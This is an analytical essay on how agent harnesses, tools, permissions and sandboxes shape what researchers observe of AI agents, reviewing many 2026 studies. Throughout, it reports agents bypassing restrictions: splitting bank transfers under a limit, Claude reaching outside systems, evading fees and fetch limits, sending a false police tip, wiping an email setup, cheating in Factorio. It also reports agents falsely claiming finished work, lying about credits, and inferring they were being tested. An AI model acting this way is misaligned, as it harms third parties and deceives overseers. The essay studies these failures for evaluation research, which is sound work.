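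The memory test used StuLife, a sequence of 1,284 tasks from a simulated year at university, with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. When the context window was 70% full, a warning prompted the agent to hand the remaining work to a new agent, along with a summary, the next steps and the complete history. By the time of a final exam question late in one run, the agents had done this 65 times. The current agent searched the history for the terms in the question and found the relevant lecture, which an earlier agent had attended 291 tasks before. On the tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, the results were:

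| Set-up | Tasks passed | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 25% | $4 |
| Subagents, but no history variable | 39% | $14 |
| Letta, a specialised memory system | 62–67% | $45–94 |
| JAZ | 73% | $16 |

The agents in the second row had to copy their instructions by hand at each handover. After several handovers, the instructions to keep records and search them had disappeared or become garbled, so most of these agents eventually stopped keeping records.

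The experiment shows that a small loop can support long-range memory, but it is weaker evidence that the model builds the memory system itself, because the prompt contained ready-made search code and a handover template with the instruction "Follow this template exactly". The researchers had largely moved the memory system from the harness's code into its prompt. They didn't test planning separately, although the next steps in each handover serve as a short plan.

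Their other experiment left more to the model. GPT-5.4 supervised GPT-5.4 nano subagents on 417 tasks involving simulated phone apps, and revised their instructions and tools between batches. The prompt described this procedure at length but contained no code for it, and the supervisor wrote new tools in five of six runs. The subagents completed 74% of the tasks. ACE, a specialised self-improvement system, reached 75% at more than five times the cost. JAZ without the history variable reached 71%, but the difference from 74% could easily be chance. Individual JAZ runs ranged from 65% to 80%, compared with 72% to 78% for ACE, perhaps because the supervisor produced a different harness in each run.

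All this blurs the line between minimal and rich scaffolding. JAZ's fixed code is minimal, but by the hundredth task an agent in it may be using managed memory, specialised tools and subagents. When tracing unexpected behaviour, knowing whether a part came from the developers' code, their prompt or the model's own work during the run is more useful than knowing whether the harness counts as minimal or rich. If an agent in such a harness emails a stranger on day three, the cause may be a search function it wrote on day one. Experimenters can test this only if they saved the function, because the model may write a different one in a new run.

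## Tools and permissions

An agent's tools, whether written by a developer or by the agent itself, determine which of the model's outputs have any effect outside the conversation. For example, a model that tends to write to strangers will look harmless in a harness without email.

The lack of a tool can also be mistaken for a character trait. In the AI Village, DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the organisers gave it only a command line and a script for using Gmail. According to Binksmith, it sometimes needs to ask other agents for help with tasks that require a graphical interface. An agent that can use the interface itself has less reason to ask, so an observer might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3.2 is unusually cooperative. Restrictions can have a similar effect, because an agent that can't reach its goal in the ordinary way may look for another and do something it would never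 have done with more freedom.

### Ability, description and permission

"The agent had access to email" can mean that the harness can send email, that the prompt mentions email, or that the agent is allowed to use it. Suppose the mapping agent has a working email program that its prompt doesn't mention. If it writes to the cartographer anyway, it must have gone looking for ways to reach people, so its email is more informative about the model than the same email from an agent with "email" in its list of tools. The agent has broken a rule if the prompt also forbids contact with strangers; otherwise it has only made a poor choice among the options left open to it.

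An agent's actual access can differ by accident from the access its instructions describe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In each case, its instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet.

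Permissions can also take the form of rules in the prompt or checks in the harness. The model may fail to follow a rule in the prompt. A check in the harness stops the action whatever the model outputs, but it usually returns an error message. The model reads this message before choosing its next action, which may be a workaround.

### A transfer limit of $1,000

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested what happens when a model gains the ability to act. They built a simulated bank whose rules prohibited single transfers above $1,000 and the splitting of larger sums to get under that limit. They then wrote 250 transfer requests. Some were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed administrative authority or appealed to an emergency.

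Each request ran in three ways. In one, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the other two it had a transfer tool and a tool for writing logs, and the bank either let forbidden transfers go through or blocked them. With two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, this made 1,500 runs. Both are old, fairly weak open models by current standards. With tools, they made or attempted forbidden transfers at these rates:

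| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% |
| Appeals to an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama's answers never broke the rules, while Mistral's did in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency cases and 2% of the authority cases, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. In one example, a model without tools refused to send $2,000 because of the transfer limit, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice. The limit prompted this workaround, since without it the model could have sent the full amount in one transfer.

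Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes unsafe behaviour. Part of the increase is guaranteed, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. Llama's willingness to carry out requests with tools that it had refused in text is more informative. But a model has to read some description of a tool before it can call it, so the experiment changed the model's input along with its abilities. Another condition could have described the transfer tool and asked the model only to advise on whether to use it. If Llama had advised against the same transfers that it made when it had the tool, that would have been much better evidence that the ability to act causes the unsafe behaviour.

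The effect also depended on the model and the request. Mistral obeyed the rules on every plain request, while Llama broke them on most. Claims of authority and emergencies, which the paper calls stressors, made Llama much more careful, perhaps because they resemble the manipulation that models are trained to refuse.

The paper's other main finding is probably an arithmetical mistake. For Llama's arithmetic requests, the paper reports that 82% of runs contained an attempted violation but only 41% a completed one, and it cites the gap as evidence that external guardrails hide a model's bad behaviour. The figures come from 100 runs, apparently 50 with blocking and 50 without. If 41 runs in each half contained an attempted violation, 82 of the 100 would have an attempt, but only the 41 unblocked ones would have a completed transfer. The gap would then reflect only the decision to block half the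 runs. Counting blocked attempts is still good advice in general, because a harness that stops every forbidden transfer will otherwise make any model look obedient.

### Six agents with an unrestricted command line

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave their agents far more freedom. They ran six agents in OpenClaw, each with persistent memory, an email account, access to a Discord server and its own virtual machine. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For about two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study provides more evidence about how agents respond to others than about what they do alone.

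The agents often followed instructions from people other than their owners. One handed over a list of 124 emails, and another disclosed a social security number, bank details and medical information from its owner's mailbox. An agent also mistook an impostor for its owner. Some let their storage fill up without telling anyone, and several reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished.

The agents also refused many requests. One consistently declined to forge the sender's address on an email and rejected at least 14 variants of instructions hidden in messages. Two agents running on Opus 4.6 turned away a person posing as their owner. Shapira's website for *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe or useful behaviour.

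An agent's refusal is good evidence about its model only if the agent could have done what it refused to do. Jarvis, one of the Kimi agents, could have altered stored emails directly because its machine shared storage with the email server. When a researcher pressed it to do so, it declined and continued to use only the normal email interface.

For several of the failures, the logs point to particular parts of the harness:

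| Incident | Likely contribution of the harness | Likely contribution of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wiped its email setup to get rid of one message | No tool for deleting an email, but an unrestricted command line | It suggested a drastic alternative and accepted approval from someone who wasn't its owner |
| Ash announced over a dozen times that it was done responding, then responded again | No way to mute incoming messages | It made promises that it couldn't keep |
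| Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code | Its earlier messages came back labelled with its own user ID | It drew the wrong conclusion from the label |
| Ash left two monitoring programs running for ever | No limit on background programs | It wrote them without a stopping condition |

The email incident began when a researcher asked Ash to delete a message containing a secret, but nobody had set up a tool for that. Ash looked for alternatives, described resetting the account as the "nuclear" option, and asked the researcher to confirm before going ahead. The reset destroyed the local email setup but left the message on the provider's server, where the owner could still read it.

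With a delete tool, Ash would very probably have deleted only one email. With neither that tool nor the command line, it would have had to say that it couldn't help. Shapira and colleagues attribute the incident to a lack of common sense, which seems right but incomplete, because the damage also required the lack of a delete tool and access to the command line, a very powerful tool. Ash did ask for confirmation, but it asked the wrong person. A harness that sent such questions to the owner would probably have prevented the loss.

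The paper gives two explanations for Ash's broken promises to stop responding. In the case study, it attributes them to the lack of a mute function and argues that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed. In the discussion, it describes the same behaviour as a weakness agents inherit from language models, which are bad at abstaining. Both may contribute. Adding a mute function and watching whether Ash used it would help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody tried this.

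Quinn, another Kimi agent, repeatedly broke off its replies on politically sensitive subjects with the message "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues trace this failure to the service through which the model's Chinese developer provides it, not to the model or the harness. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so they could have checked this by running the same model on another company's servers. Without that check, a reader of the chat might conclude that Quinn was evasive or that OpenClaw was unreliable.

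The record is uncertain in places, including on whether two agents could end a conversation on their own. In one test, a researcher asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. According to the paper, the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to Shapira's website, it lasted about an hour, and then both agents shut down their own scheduled jobs.

Very few of the failures in the study can be confidently attributed to the model or the framework. Every agent used OpenClaw, and no one added or removed a part to test its effect. Comparing the Kimi agents with the Claude agents would also be unfair, because the two groups had different owners, chat servers and visitors, and one Kimi agent, Ash, appears in eight of the 16 case studies. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example, and they don't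 claim to estimate how often they happen.

In their most useful comparison, which was accidental, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, the two agents on Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and the two agreed to be more careful. Both had the same model, framework and owner, so the difference must have come from their separate histories and notes, details of the two conversations, or chance. If two such similar agents can respond so differently, a single refusal or lapse is weak evidence about Opus 4.6 or OpenClaw.

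The paper divides failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may need a different design. The missing delete tool is contingent. The fundamental problem is that a model receives instructions and other material as one stream of tokens. OpenClaw's prompt names the owner, but the model has no reliable way to verify who wrote a given message. The model's own judgement clearly has some effect. Ash once followed a document that it had fetched from an address somebody else controlled, but it rejected every hidden instruction in a different test. The website's claim that no amount of model capability will stop an agent from trusting such a document is therefore too strong. Still, the model's judgement can't provide a guarantee, so a harness may need to check identities and approve risky actions outside the model.

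Agents don't always use the tools they have. OpenClaw lets agents schedule their own future work, so the six that Shapira and colleagues studied could have pursued projects without waiting for anyone. They rarely worked this way, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. The scheduling software often failed to start jobs, but the agents showed no more initiative after the researchers fixed it during the study, unless somebody gave them explicit instructions.

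### Workarounds on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported similar workarounds from its own work, which occurred without anyone trying to provoke them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the practical impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

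Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about a homicide to a local police department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty. A harness that let it read the page but not submit the form would have prevented it from sending this false testimony.

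PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026) adds that the detailed cases arose during ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But it also says clearer evaluations wouldn't solve the problem, because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

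The link-shortening trick is a harness artifact in the sense that it occurred because the fetch tool had limits and would disappear without them. But the tendency to work around obstacles does not come from the harness if the same model also evades fees, tokens and other restrictions in other settings. Removing the limits would therefore reveal as little about that tendency as removing the mapping agent's email account. An experimenter could instead keep the limits and add a sentence to the prompt that permits the agent to give up and report the obstacle.

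Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the cutoff applies to all of them until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The decision protects other people's websites, but a drop in unintended actions during these evaluations would no longer be evidence of a better model.

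### Approval before contacting people

The AI Village has a narrower restriction. Its agents' instructions require them to use a "request outreach approval" tool before contacting people or posting on websites meant for humans. The agent names the recipient and submits the text, and the organisers approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the organisers introduced this requirement after agents often overestimated the value of their messages to recipients or didn't consider it at all.

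This arrangement gives researchers more information than closing the email accounts would. The requests show which emails the agents would send, without the recipients having to read them. Because the agents keep their ordinary accounts and the rule is only an instruction, researchers can also check how well each model follows it by looking for emails sent without a request. However, the number of emails people receive is no longer a useful measure, because it depends on the organisers' decisions.

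The review process still affects the behavior it measures. An agent that expects a person to review its message may write a better one or not send one. Denials can also enter the agent's memory, so if it makes fewer requests after a few weeks, it might have become more considerate or only recorded which requests are denied.

Agents don't need approval to reply to somebody who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the Village. The exception for replies is sensible, but it depends on the agent's memory. An agent that falsely remembered an earlier exchange, as the mapping agent did, might mistake its first email for a reply and send it without asking. An error elsewhere in the harness would then let through the kind of email that the approval rule should catch.

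### What a sandbox removes from view

The island experiments isolated agents the most from the outside world. In the main runs, each Eko agent worked in a sandbox with its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. Cloos and colleagues added the sandbox after early runs in which agents read the source code that defined their world, and some found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others inferred from the names and layout of the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

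The sandbox made sense for a study of play. The simulator's code adds part of the player's velocity to a thrown object, so an agent with access to the code could have learned about the mid-jump throw by reading instead of discovering it. Agents that suspect they are being tested may also act for the researchers' benefit.

But the early agents' behavior was also surprising, and the sandbox prevented it without changing the model. The later agents may have been just as ready to look outside the workspace folder. The prompt for the main runs tells agents to work only inside that folder, and it would help to know whether the early agents had the same rule. If they did, they broke it. If they didn't, they were exploring the files they could reach, much as their persona encouraged them to explore the island. A run with the other folders open and the rule in place would show whether agents follow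 the rule when they are able to break it.

Experimenters therefore have to balance what they can learn against the risk to people who never agreed to take part. Open folders on an isolated machine endanger nobody, so there is little reason not to study what agents do with them. But an agent with access to live government websites can send the police false tips, and a better understanding of Claude's persistence doesn't justify that.

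How a restriction works also determines how much of the agent's behavior it hides. After the earlier security incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This preserves a record of the attempt, which a sandbox without logging would lose. But because the task ends, nobody finds out whether the agent would have accepted the block or looked for a way around it.

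Letting the run continue after a refusal would answer that question, but the next workaround might succeed. A simulated service avoids this risk. For example, a mail server that accepts messages but delivers none would let the mapping agent write to the cartographer without bothering her. The experimenters would still see everything the agent did, including whether it waited for a reply or wrote again. But she would never answer, and after a few days without a reply from anyone, a capable agent might work out that its mail was not being delivered. Any restraint it showed after that would be hard to interpret.

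## The same model in different harnesses

Removing a tool or a memory file can show what one part of a harness does. Replacing the whole harness shows whether the same model performs as well and behaves the same way in different software, though it can't isolate the effect of any one part. On coding tasks, recent models tend to score about the same in very different harnesses, but how they do the work changes more than their scores do.

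### Claude Code and Codex against plainer harnesses

In February 2026, METR published a test of whether models perform better in Claude Code and Codex than in the general-purpose harnesses METR uses for its own measurements. It measured time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, one subagent advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated one.

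Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Each bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the existing results, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculating both time horizons for thousands of these samples shows how much a harness's lead depends on which results happened to be in the data. A share near 50% is no evidence for either harness, while a share below 2.5% or above 97.5% would usually count as significant. The 14.5% is therefore weak evidence that Triframe is better than Codex, and chance could easily explain the difference.

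Neither figure shows that the harnesses are equally good. The 50.7% could reflect equal harnesses, or just noisy data on unequal ones. The comparison also doesn't cleanly test minimal against rich scaffolding, because Codex is a simple loop with a longer prompt and a better file editor, while Triframe has a more elaborate structure. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR appears to have compared each commercial harness with the stronger of its own two for that model.

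METR also read some of the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by addressing a user who wasn't there, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it repeatedly used up most of them with an automated script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them.

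METR suspects that GPT-5 has poor situational awareness and that Opus 4.5 has a strong drive to tick items off a list. The harnesses are at least as plausible a cause of these two habits, because people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, and both have elaborate prompts that recommend to-do lists for long tasks. The wasted queries look more like carelessness. But METR doesn't give counts for any of these behaviors or report how often the same models showed them in ReAct or Triframe. In an unattended run, the polite offer could matter most, because the agent may stop and wait for an answer.

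### Two copies of Opus 4.5 in the AI Village

The AI Village ran a similar comparison for much longer, but did not score it. Its organisers added a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code. According to Binksmith, the organisers noticed no major difference in competence over four months between it and the Opus 4.5 in the Village's own harness. They concluded that their harness probably doesn't hold models back much compared with other general-purpose ones.

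AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile of the agent in the Village harness, gives 117 computer actions an hour, while AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* gives 32 for the same model in Claude Code. The Claude Code agent worked mainly from the command line, where one command can replace dozens of clicks, so its lower count doesn't mean it did less. It also sent more chat messages, 11 an hour against 6. Some asked for help with a fault that hid its proposed code changes from everyone else, so that other agents had to copy the changes. The two profiles also cover different periods, and therefore different goals.

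In a summary in the second profile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributes the agent's fondness for batch automation to its command-line harness, Claude Code. During a contest to report breaking news, this agent wrote scripts that mined old notices from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and produced more than 400,000 "stories". But the first agent's profile, also written by a model, describes a similar habit. In the Village harness, that agent wrote thousands of numbered "fragments" of reflection a day, more than 845,000 in total, and later automated 75,000 arithmetic games a day. If both summaries are accurate, the pursuit of enormous counts probably comes from the model, or from being around other agents that celebrate milestones, and not from Claude Code.

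An informal comparison of one pair of agents can reveal a drastic difference, such as a harness in which the agent can hardly finish anything, but it can easily miss a moderate one, particularly when nobody is measuring and the observers know which agent is which. It also cannot show that the harness caused a difference they notice, because two copies of Opus 4.5 with separate memories would have come to behave differently even in the same harness. Running a third copy in the Village harness would have given the organisers some idea of how much.

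### Reruns as a yardstick

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as coding agents in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. As a control, they repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed whether the agent passed on 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed the result on 13%.

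They ran four of the models on nearly all the remaining tasks. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence than METR's because the interval excludes an average difference of two points between a production-grade harness and a minimal one.

Scores still differed for some pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The deficit with Qwen coincided with replies that hit the output length limit, after which OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue. In an open-world run, observers could mistake this kind of cutoff for the agent losing interest.

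Pass rates can also hide differences in how agents fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They gave all three nearly the same system prompt, so the differences should come mainly from the tools, the loop and the handling of context. For each model, pass rates in the different harnesses were within 8 points of each other. A set of rules sorted the failed runs as follows, with Qwen's count first and MiniMax's second:

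| Type of failure | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, or stopped when stuck | 20 / 15 | 15 / 16 | 3 / 1 |
| Accepted a wrong solution | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 8 |
| Ran out of time | 3 / 7 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Ran out of turns | 1 / 8 | No limit | 6 / 6 |
| Hung or crashed | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 8 |

OpenHands-SDK accepted wrong solutions with both models, in 14 of its 100 runs, while the other two harnesses never did in 200 runs. This is good evidence that the harness contributes to the failure, because a habit of only one model would not have appeared with both. Vats and Golev also claim distinct "fingerprints" for Goose and OpenCode, but the table shows little difference between them, since they share the same most common failure. They differ more clearly in the number of turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command, which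 averaged about two per task for OpenCode and 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.

The study found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this difference may be largely an accounting error. With Qwen, Goose reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task. It solved 24 of 50 tasks and averaged about 18 turns across all 50, or roughly 750 tokens a turn. That is implausibly low for input that includes the whole history at every turn, so Goose's counter probably leaves out much of that input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Liu and Han priced each type of token separately. Depending on the model, the most expensive of their three harnesses cost anywhere from under 10% more than the cheapest to three to four times more.

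### Similar records, different experiments

The nanoGPT speedrun is a closer match to open-world work, because an agent can spend days on it and choose its own methods. The agent tries to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed accuracy. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on this task, each in the paper's own Prime Agent harness and in an alternative such as Claude Code or the model developer's harness. The choice of harness had little effect on the final records compared with the variation between runs.

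The harness did change how the models experimented. In Prime Agent, the model works in a Python session that stays open, so it can keep data and functions for later use. The models more often tested ideas outside the official training script there, for instance by trying a new optimisation method on artificial data first. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many of these side experiments per training run as it did in Claude Code. Kimi K3 wrote a function for launching trials and used it for about 90 screening experiments and all 19 of its verified records. In its developer's own harness, it edited files directly and built no such tool.

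The open Python session is the likely cause, because it makes side experiments easy to run. Karten and colleagues suggest that training contributed too, since DeepSeek's own harness offers a similar way to run code. They counted the experiments by hand from only two or three runs per model and harness, so the factor of six is rough. Still, a researcher who compared only the records would have missed the change, and someone who read only the Claude Code logs might have concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely tests an idea before committing to a full run.

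Harnesses with equal records on this task may perform differently on other long tasks. On a test that requires combining facts from a very long text, GLM-5.2 scored 0.70 in Prime Agent, where it can search the text with code, and 0.42 in Pi. Karten and colleagues give no margin of error, but a harness plausibly matters more when a model has more material than it can easily handle at once, as in runs of several days.

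A harness can also preserve bad behaviour. In a run of the factory-building game Factorio, an agent running in the Prime Agent harness found console commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, and saved the trick as a reusable skill. It might have found the commands in another harness, but without a store of skills it would have been less likely to keep using them after losing its history.

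### Harnesses that models learn in training

A model may do best in a particular harness because its developer trained it there. It will have seen that harness's tool names, output formats and working habits many thousands of times. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested six models in three harnesses on ten long scenarios, such as developing a game in stages. One harness was their own, and the other two came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits for building agents. The average scores of the two companies' models were:

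| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |

Each model did best in its own company's harness, and which of the two ranks higher depends on the harness. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in its company's harness, which is negligible with ten scenarios. Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points, much more than METR's results for the same model would suggest. Perhaps long projects with repeated feedback suit Anthropic's harness, or AgencyBench's own harness suits Opus 4.5 badly. Training a model for its own company's harness isn't the only possible explanation, since GLM-4.6, from another company, gained 10.6 points in Anthropic's harness. However, Li and colleagues suspect that GLM-4.6's developer also trained it for that kind of harness.

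Companies rarely publish enough about their training to settle this, but researchers can study open models before and after further training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested models that other teams had trained on recordings of successful runs in OpenHands, along with the base models they started from. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved was:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
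|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29% | 23% | 18% | 8% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 53% | 44% | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25% | 27% | 28% | 14% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 50% | 46% | 36% | 20% |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training made the models more dependent on the harness, since Nebius loses 29 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent while its base model loses only 11. The trained models do lose more points, but not always a larger share of their score. SWE-Lego keeps 71% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while its base model keeps only 28%. SWE-Lego's results in OpenCode support the conclusion unambiguously, because training made the model worse there. It had learned to write tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't parse, so most of its runs contained no valid action, which would have looked like passivity in an experiment without a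 set task.

The paper's training experiment is better evidence that a model has an advantage in the harness it was trained in. The researchers trained a Qwen3-Coder model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its score then rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Some of the benefit carried over to the other two harnesses, as the paper emphasises, but most of it didn't.

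Thangarajah and colleagues think that a model mainly learns a harness's way of planning. As evidence, they show that a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the untrained Qwen3-Coder's score in Claude Code from 43% to 58%. But Sonnet 4.5 was a much stronger model and could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing the plan, so the plan may have contained much of the solution. The gain shows that good plans help, but it is weak evidence that unfamiliar planning habits cause the losses in other harnesses.

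### Several models in one harness

Experimenters can also keep the harness and change the model. In Akkil, Kokku and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), ten agents at a time lived in a simulated town for 15 days. The harness gave every agent a role, three kinds of memory and access to more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. Agents could vote on laws, trade credits, attack each other and burn down buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four:

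| Model | Alive at the end | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No violent or property crimes, and 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes kept accumulating throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Widespread violence and arson, and all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes and no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

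Only the model changed between the first four towns, so differences this large very probably come from the models. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each, but other runs had the same broad outcomes. Identical conditions make the comparison fair, but the difference may exist only under those conditions, just as two models can behave differently in a rich harness and alike in a bare one. Akkil and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a high crime count under identical rules makes the tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions".

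GPT-5-mini shows how this could happen. Its agents never voted, so they must have died from lack of energy. Only 21% of the standard tools were used by at least three agents, compared with 73% in the Claude town. A harness that listed the essential tools at the start, or warned agents when their energy was low, might have kept the town alive, and then nobody would have called the model dysfunctional. The Claude town's good record also depends on what one counts. It had the most confirmed lies, 18 cases of an agent begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none. Agents would have little reason to tell this lie in a harness without credits.

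Results also changed with the agents' neighbours. In the mixed town, crimes fell from 4.6% to 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraint of the other agents, which is plausible, but only three agents ran on Grok. Agents with the same model also varied widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three.

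*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a production-grade harness, Claude Code, for the same purpose. Fourteen models played a survival game together for seven hours, with the same prompt, tools and instructions. Claude models got the three highest scores, and GPT-6 Astra came sixth. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect the model and the harness together, and that one run can't establish a reliable ranking. Anthropic has optimised Claude Code for its own models, so the harness may have favoured them. GPT-6 Astra might have placed higher if all 14 models had run in Codex.

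Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 actions in the whole run and built a complete house, mostly by writing scripts to do the repetitive work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 13,117 actions, many of them single steps, and built only one piece of a house. Claude Code makes writing scripts easy, so a harness without a command line might have narrowed this gap.

Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a house, but only three fitted a lock on the door. The lock required two units of wood and one of stone, and its instructions were on the same page as those for the house. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other tasks as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the pieces, so they lost track of the lock, which no counter covered. Claude Code's compaction may also have removed the line about the lock from the model's input by then.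 Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may tend to overlook finishing touches in any harness, or they may have missed the lock only because they were working from a summary that left it out.

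## Why minimal and production-grade harnesses show different failures

Adding parts to a harness changes both the number and the kinds of failures an observer sees. Some parts hide a weakness in the model by compensating for it, while others introduce failures of their own. An agent that gets further with its task can also fail in new ways, because it reaches situations that a less successful agent never does.

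A fix in the harness hides a model's weakness without removing it. If a model can't tell a wall from a path in a picture, a developer can list the walkable squares in the prompt, and the agent will stop walking into walls. But the model still can't see the difference, so the problem will return when the agent has to use a screen that nobody has converted into text.

Components added to a harness cause failures because most of them produce text, which the model tends to treat as true. A critic (a separate model call that reviews the agent's progress) reads the same history as the agent, so it can pick up a false claim and repeat it as advice. Production-grade harnesses also carry over conventions from the work they were designed for. METR observed GPT-5 making offers to an absent user in Codex, which is probably an example.

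Failures that come from getting further are easy to misread. Suppose the mapping agent sometimes promises a company a feature that doesn't exist, which it can do only if a company writes to it. In a bare harness, it publicises the program so badly that a company writes in only 5 runs out of 100, and it makes a false promise in 3 of them. In a rich harness, a company writes in 90 runs out of 100, and it makes a false promise in 18. The rate per run is a product:

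P(failure) = P(situation arises) × P(failure, given the situation)

The overall rate of false promises is 5% × 60% = 3% in the bare harness and 90% × 20% = 18% in the rich one. The rich harness shows six times as many false promises, although its agent is a third as likely to make one when a company asks.

The table lists some failures of long runs and where each tends to appear. Many of the examples come from single runs, so the middle column gives only tendencies.

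| Failure | Harness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | Minimal | Nothing supplies the same information as text |
| Repeating an action that has already failed | Mostly minimal | Nothing detects the loop or suggests an alternative |
| Quoting prices or dates without checking | Minimal | No procedure requires a look-up |
| Stopping to address an absent user | Production-grade | Its prompt and loop suit interactive work |
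| Following a wrong label, map or hint | Rich | The model trusts text that the harness supplies |
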